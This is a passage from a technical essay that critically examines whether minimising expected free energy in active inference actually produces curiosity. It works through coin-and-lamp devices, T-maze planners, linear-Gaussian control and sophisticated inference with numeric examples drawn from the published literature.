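A small device illustrates what the identity implies about curiosity. It has a camera pointed at a fair coin and a lamp that can shine red or green. If the lamp shines red for heads and green for tails, it shines red half the time, so −ln P(red) is 0.693 nats. Given red, the coin is heads with probability 1, and the probability that the coin is heads and the camera records heads is 0.5. The expected free energy of red is therefore ln 1 − ln 0.5, which is also 0.693 nats.

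Now suppose the device always shows red. Red has probability 1, so its surprisal is 0. Red leaves heads and tails equally likely, so the expected free energy is also ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0, and the identity holds for both devices.

Expected free energy equals the expected surprisal of the observations minus the information gain, which is the information the observations carry about external states. For the device that matches its lamp to the coin, red already implies heads, so the information gain from seeing the coin is 0. For the device that always shows red, the lamp leaves heads and tails equally likely, so the gain is 0.693 nats. The information gain is therefore higher for the device that ignores the coin than for the one that responds to it.

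Neither device can control whether its camera is covered, so we add two that can. Each has a shutter over its camera and a buzzer that sounds on a quarter of trials. The reluctant device opens its shutter only when the buzzer sounds, and the eager device only when the buzzer is silent. Both always register the buzzer.

| Device and action | Surprisal of the action | Expected surprisal of observations | Information gain | Expected free energy |
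|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching device shows red | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Constant device shows red | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Reluctant device opens its shutter | 1.386 | 2.079 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Reluctant device keeps it shut | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Eager device opens its shutter | 0.288 | 0.981 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| Eager device keeps it shut | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

Opening the shutter yields 0.693 nats of information for both devices, and keeping it shut yields none. The reluctant device keeps it shut on three trials out of four, yet its behaviour fits expected free energy exactly as well as the eager device's. The identity therefore doesn't imply a drive for information, if such a drive makes a system more likely to choose informative actions.

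A defender could say that the reluctant device values information but has a stronger preference against the observations that come with an open shutter. This description is consistent with the arithmetic, but the only evidence for the preference is that the device seldom opens its shutter, and rewiring the buzzer would reverse both the preference and the behaviour.

The two terms always offset each other in this way. For a precise agent, the external path determines the observations, so every bit of unpredictability in the observations counts as information about the outside. The same unpredictability raises their expected surprisal by the same amount. When the observations also determine the action, as they do for all four devices, subtracting one from the other leaves

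G(a) = KL(P(o|a)‖P(o))

This is risk alone, the quantity that KL control minimises. If the observations don't determine the action, the form with information gain also has the leftover term from the general formula for G, so it is only a lower bound, as Da Costa and colleagues state.

A further problem is that the information gain in Friston and colleagues' formula is zero for every particle that meets their definition. Friston and colleagues include internal states in the "autonomous path" whose surprisal they calculate, and they require the internal path to encode the correct belief about the outside, given the blanket. Once that internal path is known, the sensory path can't change the belief any further. The constant device has an information gain of 0.693 nats only if nothing inside it records how the coin fell.

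### The ambiguity term

The other way to split expected free energy is into risk and ambiguity. A precise agent has no ambiguity, because external states determine what it observes. In the continuous version, ambiguity is the same for every action. Ambiguity therefore cannot favour one action over another in either case.

Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the term is "redundant as a description of conservative particles", but say that applications keep it so that simulated agents will seek out unambiguous situations and thus behave like conservative particles. This is a reasonable design choice, but it goes beyond the derivation. In the one-step T-maze, where every move had the same risk, this term, which the derivation makes constant, produced all of the agent's preference for looking.

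In a footnote, Friston and colleagues consider whether their assumption makes information gain trivial, since for conservative particles this gain reduces to the entropy of the sensory path given the autonomous path. They reply that one can often describe a particle with noisy senses as conservative by treating the noise as fast external states.

That extends the result to more systems, but it removes the distinction between information and noise. The lamp that flashes red or blue at random had an epistemic value of zero, but if whatever produces the colour counts as an external state, watching the lamp yields 0.693 nats. In the T-maze, the errors that make an arm's payoff unreliable would also become external states. Entering an arm would then yield 0.693 nats, as much as the cue, and the agent would no longer prefer the cue.

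Da Costa and colleagues' own demonstration has a related difficulty. In their T-maze, one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other loses $1,000 per step, and a cue shows which is which. They explain that the agent visits the cue because staying in the middle is more ambiguous. But as they describe the maze, an agent in the middle observes only its location, whichever arm holds the reward. The state fully determines this observation, so the ambiguity is zero in the middle, just as it is at the cue. The risk is also equal, because the preferences are over states and treat the two places alike. The explanation works only if the agent's observations in the middle are random, as they were at the uninformative locations in Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries's maze.

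### Horizons and strange particles

Friston and colleagues exclude inert particles from their claim about curiosity because nobody could observe whether the interior of such a particle minimises free energy. Their example is the interior of a black hole, and they present the exclusion as ruling out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind.

They also write that they have been "deliberately vague" about the time horizon over which expected free energy applies. Some particles may have a short horizon and respond largely by reflex, as bacteria do when they swim along a chemical gradient. Others may have a long horizon and show "more adaptive" behaviour, such as curiosity. The derivation holds for either horizon, so it doesn't explain why a particular system has a long one.

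Strange particles come closest to agents that plan. Because such a particle's actions are hidden from its internal states, it has to infer them from their effects. Friston and colleagues imagine a fish that seems to an observer to be searching for food. On their account, the fish believes that the water carries it along and happens to bring food to its mouth, and its movements make this belief come true. They add that the fish could still learn to recognise its own control over what happens.

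This arrangement doesn't by itself make the fish curious, because what the fish does depends on its prior beliefs about how it acts. Its internal states minimise a "generalised" free energy that covers beliefs about action, but its active states still reduce present variational free energy, as in the 2013 theory. The derivation identifies the fish's prior beliefs about how it acts with expected free energy, which is compatible with avoiding information, as the shutters show.

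Two simulations in the paper illustrate the role of these prior beliefs. In one, the modellers specify a repeating pattern of movement directly, and the simulated arm produces something like handwriting. In the other, they remove prior preferences and have the agent evaluate expected free energy for each possible eye movement. Given a picture that might show an upright, inverted or rotated face, the agent makes eight eye movements to places that help it tell these possibilities apart, and it tends not to return to the place it has just inspected. Both agents follow the same general scheme, but only the second searches for information, because the modellers programmed it to score eye movements by expected free energy.

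Da Costa and colleagues also describe active inference as universal, in the sense that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the assumptions can be rewritten as an active inference algorithm, including those with no exploration bonus. If these algorithms also have an expected free energy, having one can't be what makes an agent explore.

### Blankets and beliefs

Most published criticism concerns an earlier step in the argument, where a Markov blanket allows an observer to interpret a system's internal states as holding beliefs. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) noticed that Friston's papers used two definitions of a blanket. One requires that internal and external states don't directly affect each other, and the other requires that they are statistically independent once the blanket's present state is known.

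Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables, one each for the internal, external, sensory and active states. Noise disturbs each variable, and each tends to return to zero. Every influence that the definition permits has a strength of −2/3, and the internal and external variables have no direct connection. Yet these two variables are still correlated at 0.15 when the sensory and active variables, which form the blanket, are held fixed. The correlation remains because the blanket's present state doesn't preserve everything that has passed through it. In another example, internal and external states influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but the system's parameters happen to balance so that the two are independent given the blanket.

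Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that some of the criticisms were correct but that none undermined the principle. They said the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and that early papers hadn't made this explicit. In the version based on paths, by contrast, independence follows from the pattern of influence, because the surprisal of a whole path is a sum of terms, none of which contains both internal and external states. But this requires knowing the whole history of the blanket, not only its present state.

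Biehl and colleagues also disproved the 2013 lemma that connected the motion of internal states to beliefs. In one counterexample, the active state affects the external state, while the internal state is not connected to anything. The correct belief about the external state then varies with the active state, so the internal state alone cannot encode it.

Even where the lemma holds, the belief can be badly wrong. Biehl and colleagues constructed a chain of four variables in which the correct belief about the external state is a bell curve centred on half the sensory value. A "belief" always centred on zero also satisfies the lemma. That belief is wrong by 2 nats when the sensory value is 4, and the error grows without limit as the sensory value increases.

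Later versions avoid these proofs by assigning the belief to the most probable internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues accept that their technical objections don't apply to this proposal, but point out that the most probable internal state is a function of the blanket. It therefore can't contain more information about the outside than the blanket does, and it is unclear in what sense the belief belongs to the interior.

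Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the derivation's assumptions. They studied the simplest systems that could qualify, with linear equations and weak connections between their parts. Even in these systems, the conditions held only in "a very narrow space of parameters". The groups of states generally had to influence each other symmetrically, whereas organisms and their environments usually affect each other asymmetrically.

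Aguilera and colleagues found another problem in the step from mathematics to behaviour. The theory used the average direction in which a system moves when its blanket is in a given state to infer how its most probable state changes over time. In their simulations, the two soon diverged because only the theoretical quantity accumulated random errors and drifted. They compare this inference to predicting an individual animal's behaviour from the fact that its population maximises fitness on average. In weakly connected systems, the inference was valid only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it.

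The 2022 derivation avoids part of this criticism because it needs no steady state, and a conservative particle has no noise of its own to push it off its most probable path. But assuming no such noise limits the result to systems where noise is negligible, and the derivation doesn't show that organisms have suitable blankets. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports difficulties in two further standard models. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) concludes that many of the assumptions fail for brains when read strictly. For example, X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses.

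Defenders have responded by loosening the definition. According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), nearly all systems have Markov blankets "in the appropriate sense" as their number of dimensions grows. These "soft" blankets don't completely seal off the interior, and their material can change over time. Even a candle flame, Friston's 2013 example of something without a blanket, might have one. The principle then covers more systems, but having a blanket reveals less about each one, as Pearson's simulation of chemical spots suggested.

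In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that identifies variables the modeller can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a thing and its surroundings. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket in the world without a further argument that the model's divisions exist there too.

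These criticisms leave Da Costa and colleagues' identity intact, because it doesn't use a blanket or involve any claim about what the agent represents. But someone must still decide which states belong to the agent, and the information gain depends on that decision. The device that always shows red gains 0.693 nats on every toss if the camera is part of the device, but observes nothing and gains nothing if the camera is part of its surroundings. In both cases, the lamp shines red and the expected free energy is zero.

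## When the information term makes no difference to action

An agent can minimise expected free energy, G, and still show no curiosity, even though *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes the objective as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". The agent chooses by comparing the scores of its plans, and adding the same number to every score does not change the comparison. Epistemic value therefore affects behaviour only if the agent expects to learn more from some actions than from others. In the T-maze, the agent expected to learn 0.693 nats from the cue and 0.368 from an arm. In some of the models that engineers use most, it expects to learn the same amount from every action.

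### Steering with an ordinary sensor

A robot moves along a line and measures its position x with a noisy sensor. In a linear-Gaussian model, each command changes the position by a known amount, plus a random disturbance that follows a bell curve. The sensor reading is o = Cx + noise, where C is a fixed multiplier (a matrix when tracking several quantities) and the noise has the same variance R at every position. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, computes exact beliefs for such models.

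Suppose the robot forecasts that some plan will take it to a position with mean μ and variance Σ. Its next reading then offers

information gain = ½ ln det(CΣCᵀ + R) − ½ ln det R

where det is the determinant of a matrix. In one dimension with C = 1, this simplifies to ½ ln(1 + Σ/R). A forecast variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1 give 0.549 nats.

The predicted mean μ does not appear in the formula because the entropy of a bell curve depends on its width, not its centre. The robot's commands move the centre without changing the width, so a plan to drive one metre and a plan to drive a hundred both have an expected information gain of 0.549 nats. Ambiguity, ½ ln(2πeR), is also the same for both.

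*On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* (Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, 2021) proves that G in such models equals risk plus a constant. An agent that minimizes G therefore makes the same choices as a KL control agent. If its commands only shift the mean, it also makes the same choices as an agent that considers only its preferences.

Koudahl and colleagues made the stronger claim that linear-Gaussian agents "do not exhibit epistemic drives under any circumstances". Their evidence includes a simulation in which commands multiply the state instead of adding to it, so they change the forecast's width as well as its centre. The agent believes it is near the point (1, 1), prefers readings near (3, 3), and can multiply both coordinates by 1, 2, 3 or 4. The last column of the table, which follows from their settings, gives the variance left in each coordinate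 after the reading.

| Multiply by | Cost under preferences | Information gain | G | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.27 | 1.10 | 4.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5.27 | 1.79 | 3.48 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 6.60 | 2.40 | 4.21 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 9.27 | 2.89 | 6.38 | 0.94 |

The preference term is the same whether the agent multiplies by 1 or by 2, so the agent chooses 2 only because it offers 0.69 nats more information. Koudahl and colleagues point out that G is still risk plus a constant here, and conclude that the preference term balances the information term. But writing G this way moves the information into the risk without removing it. The claim that there is no epistemic drive is therefore correct for commands that only shift the mean, but too strong for commands that multiply.

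Even so, "curiosity" would be an odd name for the choice of 2. Doubling the position also doubles the agent's error about it, so the reading has more error to correct. The agent gains more information than it would by staying put, but it ends up less certain of where it is.

### A sensor that works better in some places

In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Daniel Corva gets a more recognisable kind of curiosity by changing one assumption. The observation noise now depends on the agent's position, just as a radio signal becomes harder to read with distance. In Corva's simplest example, the noise variance is R(x) = 1 + x². The agent starts at x = 0 and can stay there or move to x = 2, and its forecast has a variance of 2 in either case.

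| Action | Noise variance | Information gain | Gain if the noise were always 1 | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 1 | ½ ln 3 = 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Move to 2 | 5 | ½ ln(7/5) = 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.43 |

When the noise is constant, the agent has no informational reason to prefer either action. When the noise depends on position, staying offers about three times as much information as moving, even though the objective is unchanged.

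These figures use the noise at the predicted position, but the agent doesn't know exactly where it will be. If it averages the noise over its whole forecast, the noise variances become 3 and 7, and the information gains fall to 0.26 and 0.13 nats. Staying is still more informative, but its advantage shrinks from 0.38 nats to 0.13. Corva shows that any reasonable rule for evaluating the noise lets information gain vary. The example suggests that the choice of rule can still greatly affect how curious the agent is.

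An approximation can even create a preference for clear readings where the exact model has none. Kouw (2024), in *Planning to avoid ambiguous states through Gaussian approximations to non-linear sensors*, simulated a robot that had to cross a plane. A station in the middle of its direct path measured the robot's angle and distance. The measurement noise was the same everywhere, so the exact ambiguity was too. But angle and distance are nonlinear functions of position, so the agent had to approximate them. A linear approximation keeps ambiguity constant. A second-order approximation includes the curvature of the sensor's response and counts part of it as extra noise, which makes the area around the station look ambiguous.

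In 100 simulated runs, every version of the agent steered around the station, but the version with both the second-order approximation and the ambiguity term kept furthest away. The versions that lacked either one sometimes lost track of the robot. The extra caution was useful because the agent's approximate beliefs were poor near the station. But the caution came from how the modeller simplified the sensor, and G was the same objective with either approximation.

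Actions can change what an agent learns without changing how much it learns. Suppose an agent tracks two coordinates, each with a variance of 1. In one location its sensors have noise variances of 1 and 2, and in another 2 and 1. The information gain is 0.549 nats in both locations. An agent that needed to know only the first coordinate would have reason to prefer the first location, but a nat of information about either coordinate adds the same amount to epistemic value. Corva uses a smooth version of this example to show that information gain can stay constant even when the agent's remaining uncertainty depends on its actions.

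### The dual effect

Control engineers studied the same issue long before active inference. In 1960, A. A. Feldbaum observed that a controller facing an uncertain process has to steer it and may also need to disturb it to find out how it responds. In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse gave a precise definition, in which control has a dual effect if actions change both the state and how accurately the controller can know it.

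Without a dual effect, a controller with linear dynamics and quadratic costs can estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were correct, a property engineers call certainty equivalence. Corva argues that active inference researchers rediscovered this property when they found that linear-Gaussian agents reduce to KL control. The comparison works for commands that shift the mean. When commands multiply the state, the agent's remaining variance depends on its actions, as the earlier table shows. There is then a dual effect, even though G is still risk plus a constant.

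Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued that certainty equivalence holds only when there is no dual effect. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found an error in that argument and gave a counterexample. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, explain how the two can come apart by using a very small model:

y = θu + noise

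Here u is the command, y is the response and θ is a number that the controller must learn. If the noise has variance 1 and the controller's belief about θ has variance P, one response changes P to P/(1 + Pu²). A command of 0 leaves P unchanged, so the response provides no information about θ. Starting from P = 1, a command of 1 halves the variance and provides 0.35 nats of information, while a command of 2 cuts it to a fifth and provides 0.80 nats.

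The controller may still have no reason to experiment. Suppose its future cost will be θ² whatever it does. If its estimate of θ is m, the expected cost is m² + P. A large command reduces P but spreads out the values m might take afterwards. The average of m² rises by exactly as much as P falls, so knowing θ better doesn't lower the expected cost. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the future costs with this property are exactly those that satisfy a heat equation, with P in place of time. The larger command would still have the higher epistemic value in G. A dual effect can therefore make epistemic value vary between actions without guaranteeing that learning will help the agent.

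### When preferences outweigh information

An agent may expect to learn more from one action and still choose another. Corva simulated a continuous version of the T-maze with two agents. One agent's cue sensor was precise near the cue and noisy elsewhere, and the other's was equally noisy everywhere. In the first layout, the cue was in the arm that both agents initially thought held the reward, so both went there. The agent with the variable sensor read the cue, learned that it was in the wrong arm and crossed to the other one. The agent with constant noise stayed. This shows that modelling the sensor correctly helps an agent use what it observes. It doesn't show that the information term made the agent visit the cue, because the agent already preferred that arm.

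Corva then moved the cue off that route. The information term now favoured going towards the cue by 1.72 nats, but preferences favoured going the other way by 4.49 nats, so the agent's first action followed its preferences. Sharper preferences would have widened the gap.

This agent planned only one step ahead, so its score left out whatever it could later do with the information. Corva has since tested longer plans and reports the results on the software's page, *cpomdp*, on PyPI, a public index of Python programs. In a corridor with a cue, Corva's program checked every possible sequence of the five permitted moves. The best plan went straight for the goal when plans had up to six steps, and visited the cue first when they had seven or more. With the information term removed, this change came at about ten steps. In this task, the reward for information made the agent take the detour with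 shorter plans, but the agent also took it without that reward when it planned far enough ahead.

### A world in full view

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* notes that one part of the information term remains even when an agent can see the whole state of its world and has learned how that world works. Such an agent has no ambiguity, and its novelty term is zero. But its information gain about the state becomes the entropy of its forecast, which is zero only if the agent can predict the outcome with certainty.

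Suppose an agent can see a lamp and knows that one button always turns it red, while another turns it red or blue with equal probability. If the agent's model treats the colour as part of the state and not as sensor noise, pressing the random button has an epistemic value of 0.693 nats, because the agent will find out which colour came up, although it will learn nothing about how the buttons work.

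To avoid this, Alireza Furutanpey and Schahram Dustdar, in their paper on intrinsic motivation, removed the state term from their agent's objective and added a penalty for unpredictable transitions. No adjustment is needed in a fully visible, deterministic world that the agent already knows, such as a sliding-tile puzzle, because every move has an epistemic value of zero. An agent that minimises G there only pursues its preferences.

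### Searching under the streetlight

When epistemic value does vary, it can favour questions that are easy to answer over questions that matter. Da Costa and colleagues connect this to the "streetlight effect", in which someone who loses their keys at night looks first under a street lamp because it is easy to see there. They attribute the effect to minimising ambiguity.

For example, suppose the keys have a 10% chance of being under the lamp and a 90% chance of being on a dark verge. A search under the lamp always finds the keys if they are there, while a search of the verge finds them 60% of the time if they are there.

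| Place | Chance of finding the keys | Ambiguity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the lamp | 10% | 0 | 0.325 |
| On the verge | 54% | 0.606 | 0.084 |

An agent that doesn't care about finding the keys will look under the lamp, because it learns more from a clear answer about an unlikely place than from an unreliable search of the verge, where the keys are more likely to be. It will search the verge first if it has even a fairly weak preference for finding them. The log-probability of "found" under its preferences has to exceed that of "not found" by only about 0.55.

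If the agent looks under the lamp and finds nothing, it knows that the keys are on the verge, and it would learn nothing more about where they are by searching either place. An agent that minimised ambiguity alone would keep looking under the lamp, where its observations are clearest. An agent that minimises G will search the verge, but only if it prefers to find the keys.

### Whether the missing curiosity counts against the theory

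In a peer review published by the same journal, one reviewer of Koudahl and colleagues' proof argued that the lack of curiosity came from their generative model, which left no uncertainty for actions to resolve, and not from the free energy principle. The reviewer expected exploration to appear if the agent also had to learn the parameters of its model, and pointed out that neural networks can learn noise that varies with the surroundings. The examples from Corva and from Wang and colleagues support this explanation, because changing the noise from a constant to R(x), or making the effect of a command unknown, is enough to make some actions more informative than others.

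But this defence makes it harder to claim that curiosity is universal. Friston and colleagues call expected free energy "a fairly universal objective function". Even if every agent minimised it, an agent whose actions couldn't affect how much it learned would never choose an action in order to learn. Whether an agent is curious depends on its sensors, what its actions can change and how it models both, as well as on its objective.

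An incurious animal is also weak evidence against the theory unless independent measurements have established both its sensor noise and its preferences.

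## Information for its own sake and information as a means

In Corva's corridor, an agent with no reward for information still went to read the cue once it planned about ten steps ahead, so its preferences alone must have justified the detour. An ordinary expected-utility planner also treats information as a means to a better payoff. If such planners already gather information before acting, it is unclear what epistemic value adds.

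### A second move in the T-maze

The one-step T-maze can't settle this, because an agent with only one move can't act on what it learns. Suppose instead that the agent has two moves, and that if it enters an arm on the first, it must stay there for the second and receives another payoff. The odds and payoffs are as before, so the correct arm yields +2 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. Under the agent's preferences, the surprisal is 0.143 nats for a payoff of +2, 2.143 for a payoff of 0 (as at the cue) and 4.143 for a payoff of −2.

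A planner that counts only these costs, but can choose its second move after seeing the cue, compares two totals:

cue, then the arm it indicates: 2.143 + (0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 4.143) = 2.69

an arm straight away: 2 × (0.5 × 0.143 + 0.5 × 4.143) = 4.29

The planner reads the cue even though its score has no information term. The 1.6 improvement in score is the expected payoff from one visit to the correct arm. The planner would still read the cue without the rule that the first arm is final. If it could switch after a bad first payoff, entering an arm first would score 3.01, still worse than the 2.69 for reading the cue first. But the planner reads the cue only when doing so improves its score. If it starts out more than 75% sure of the correct side, it skips the cue, because two payoffs from the likelier arm are worth more than one from the arm it knows to be correct.

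A planner restricted to fixed plans misses the saving, as Sajid and colleagues' utility-maximising mouse did. Any plan that goes from the cue to an arm ends in the wrong one half the time, so it costs 4.29, like every other fixed plan. The two kinds of planner take an average and a minimum in opposite orders:

fixed plan: min over moves of E[cost]

policy: E[min over moves of cost]

Here E averages over what the cue might show. The second quantity can't exceed the first, because an agent can ignore the cue. Decision theorists since Ronald Howard in 1966 have called the difference between the two the value of information.

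Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, describe nearly the same game as "engineered to confound" agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. Every fixed sequence does, but Bayesian decision theory doesn't restrict agents to fixed sequences. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* makes the narrower, correct claim that an agent that doesn't represent its own uncertainty about the maze has no incentive to read the cue. But an agent can represent its uncertainty and take it into account when planning without being rewarded for reducing it.

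### Sophisticated inference

The scheme that Friston and colleagues propose in the same paper removes the restriction to fixed plans. They call it sophisticated inference, after the use of "sophistication" in economics for having beliefs about beliefs. The agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do. The score of a move becomes

G(move) = risk + ambiguity + E[G(next move)]

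where the average runs over the observations that might follow and the moves the agent would then choose. Applying the formula repeatedly produces a tree of possible futures. To keep the tree manageable, the agent can drop branches whose probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16.

The table gives the lowest total cost in the two-step maze for each kind of planner, depending on its first move.

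| Planner | Cue first | Arm first | Advantage of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans, preferences only | 4.29 | 4.29 | 0 |
| Fixed plans, with epistemic value | 2.90 | 3.55 | 0.65 |
| Policies, preferences only | 2.69 | 4.29 | 1.60 |
| Policies, with epistemic value (sophisticated inference) | 1.99 | 3.77 | 1.78 |

Epistemic value is the only reason for the planner with fixed plans to read the cue. Its best plan is to look at the cue twice, because of the double counting described earlier. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* reports the same preference in a similar maze, under every setting shown for planning. For the planner with policies, epistemic value adds only 0.18 to an existing advantage of 1.60.

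### Epistemic value as a substitute for planning ahead

One could therefore see epistemic value as compensating for a planner's failure to consider how it will use what it learns. Wei (2024) develops this idea mathematically in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. Wei's benchmark is the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the highest expected reward available to an agent that updates its beliefs as it goes. An open-loop planner also updates its beliefs when observations arrive, but plans as if it won't. Minimising the standard version of G amounts to open-loop planning with information gain added to the reward.

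Wei proves upper bounds on how much reward each of these planners loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy:

open-loop planner: loss ≤ A + K d R I / (1 − d)²

expected free energy: loss ≤ A + K d R I / (1 − d)² − K I / (1 − d)

I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, R is the largest possible reward, and d is the discount factor, which sets how much less each later step counts. K depends on how differently the planners behave, and A covers other errors in their choices. The information reward lowers the bound by the last term. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 2, that removes about 6% of the part of the bound that depends on information. The theorem only bounds performance, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent with the information reward will earn more in a given environment.

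The theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent's preferences must be strong enough that an observation, on average, adds more to its reward than it takes away from its future information gain. Its choices must be at least as close to the Bayes-optimal ones, by a certain measure, as the open-loop planner's. Every step must also offer at least 2 nats of information. A question with two equally likely answers offers only 0.693 nats, so the T-maze doesn't qualify. An agent would need something like a new question with eight equally likely answers at every step. Wei calls the conditions conservative and adds that, in many environments, uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which all three planners behave much alike.

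There is still a practical case for this substitute. An agent with four actions has about a million fixed ten-step plans, but if each step also has two possible observations, these become a tree of about a billion branches. Engineers already use other shortcuts for such problems, and some switch to gathering information when the agent becomes too uncertain. Such an information reward is a tool for approximating good decisions, and one would judge it by how much reward it helps the agent collect.

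This defence doesn't apply to sophisticated inference. Wei points out that a sophisticated agent already takes future observations into account, as the Bayes-optimal policy does, and then adds information gain on top. The extra term no longer compensates for anything and may leave the agent "distracted" from its task.

### When active inference maximises reward

The distraction disappears if preferences are strong enough. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define preferences as proportional to exp(λ × reward) and let λ grow without limit, until the agent prefers only the states with the highest reward. Dividing the score by λ doesn't change any choice, and leaves

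G/λ = −(expected reward) − (information terms)/λ + constant

As λ grows, the information terms shrink to nothing and serve only to break ties between equally rewarding options.

In this limit, Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme, which scores fixed plans, chooses the reward-maximising action when it looks one step ahead, but they can't guarantee this for longer horizons. The T-maze shows how the scheme can fail over longer horizons. Suppose reading the cue lowers the payoff by 0.1. Every fixed plan that includes the cue is then slightly worse than one that doesn't, and the information terms are too small to make up the difference. The agent therefore gambles, with an expected payoff of 0, although reading the cue first would have given it an expected payoff of 1.5.

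Sophisticated inference does maximise reward over any finite horizon in the same limit. It then coincides with backward induction, a standard method that finds the best last action for every situation, then the best action before it, and so on back to the present. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding. If the agent can't observe the state directly, the proof also assumes that its beliefs are exact. In practice, sophisticated inference generally relies on approximations, so how closely it maximises reward depends on their accuracy.

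These results show that active inference can reproduce ordinary reward maximisation only when the reward for information is negligible. They therefore do not support the claim that agents need such a reward to act well.

### Policies from epistemic priors

Nuijten and de Vries (2026) show in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* that the epistemic priors described earlier can also produce policies without an explicit tree search. Their agent infers a joint distribution over future states and actions, in which an action can depend on the state that comes before it. The probability of each action given that state is the policy. If the agent instead treats actions as independent of states, it produces only fixed plans.

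Nuijten and de Vries tested this in the Reactivity Maze. At full dial, the payoff is 1 for the correct goal and −1 for a wrong location. The payoff for a safe state is 0.33. Leaving the cue puts the agent at a random location, so its next move must depend on both what it learned and where it ends up. Each agent played 100 episodes.

| Agent | Reward for information | Actions can depend on states | Cue visits | Correct goal at full dial | Mean reward |
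|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Epistemic priors, independent actions | Yes | No | 100% | 1% | −0.06 |
| G, fixed plans | Yes | No | 55% | 12% | 0.07 |
| Planning correction | No | Yes | 0% | 44% | −0.12 |
| KL control | No | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

The agent with epistemic priors and independent actions went to the cue every time but almost never used it. This is good evidence that seeking information and making plans that depend on it are separate abilities.

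The experiment is less informative about whether an agent needs a reward for information. Neither agent without one visited the cue, but the formula for their plans lets later actions depend on which goal is correct even if the agent hasn't been to the cue. These agents had no reason to visit it because they planned as if they would know the correct goal anyway. Nuijten and de Vries didn't test a planner that maximises reward while keeping track of what it will know. Given the payoffs, such a planner would probably read the cue, since it could then expect about 1, compared with 0.33 for the safe state and 0 for guessing between the goals.

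### A sign of no use

Epistemic value makes a difference to a good planner only when the agent can't use the information. Suppose an agent has one move left. It can take a sure payoff, which it prefers to getting nothing by Δ nats, or it can read a sign that shows whether a stranger's fair coin landed heads or tails this morning, which has no bearing on any payoff.

| Last move | Pragmatic value, relative to nothing | Epistemic value | Total |
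|---|---|---|---|
| Take the payoff | Δ | 0 | Δ |
| Read the sign | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

An expected-utility agent takes the payoff however small Δ is, because no later decision depends on the sign and so the value of information from reading it is zero. An agent that minimises G reads the sign whenever Δ is below 0.693, that is, whenever it assigns the payoff less than twice the probability it assigns to getting nothing. Sophisticated inference makes the same choice as minimising G, since there is no later move to consider.

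*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* reports a version of this in its simulations. When each arm gave a reward half the time whichever side the cue indicated, the cue was useless, but the agent minimising G still preferred to visit it. In other runs, where the reward was informative but weak or unreliable, the agent read the cue and then went back to the start without trying to collect the reward.

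An agent will also give up more for information when there is more to learn. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of 52! orders, so reading through it yields 156 nats if the agent's model includes the order as a hidden state. Hardly any preference a modeller would specify could outweigh that, and the agent could gain another 156 nats by shuffling the pack and reading it again.

In terms of expected utility, this is a mistake, because the agent gives up something it prefers and gets nothing it can use. Wei advises setting the preferences so that the total available reward outweighs the total available information. That works, but the modeller has to know roughly how much useless information the environment contains. The modeller could also leave the coin or the cards out of the agent's model, or give each reading of the sign half the preferred probability of seeing no sign. Reading the sign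 then scores 0.693 nats lower under the preferences, which exactly cancels the information gain. Each of these fixes requires the modeller to decide in advance which information is worth having.

Supporters of active inference can reply that curiosity is part of what they set out to explain. Friston and colleagues write that expected free energy makes an agent seek information "beyond what is necessary for solving a particular task". According to *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, the balance depends on the stakes, and epistemic value dominates when an agent's actions have little else to offer. On this view, an agent can reasonably spend a spare moment on a useless sign, and in a changing world it can rarely be sure that a fact will stay useless. In the last-move case, however, the fact cannot become useful later, so the agent must value the information for itself.

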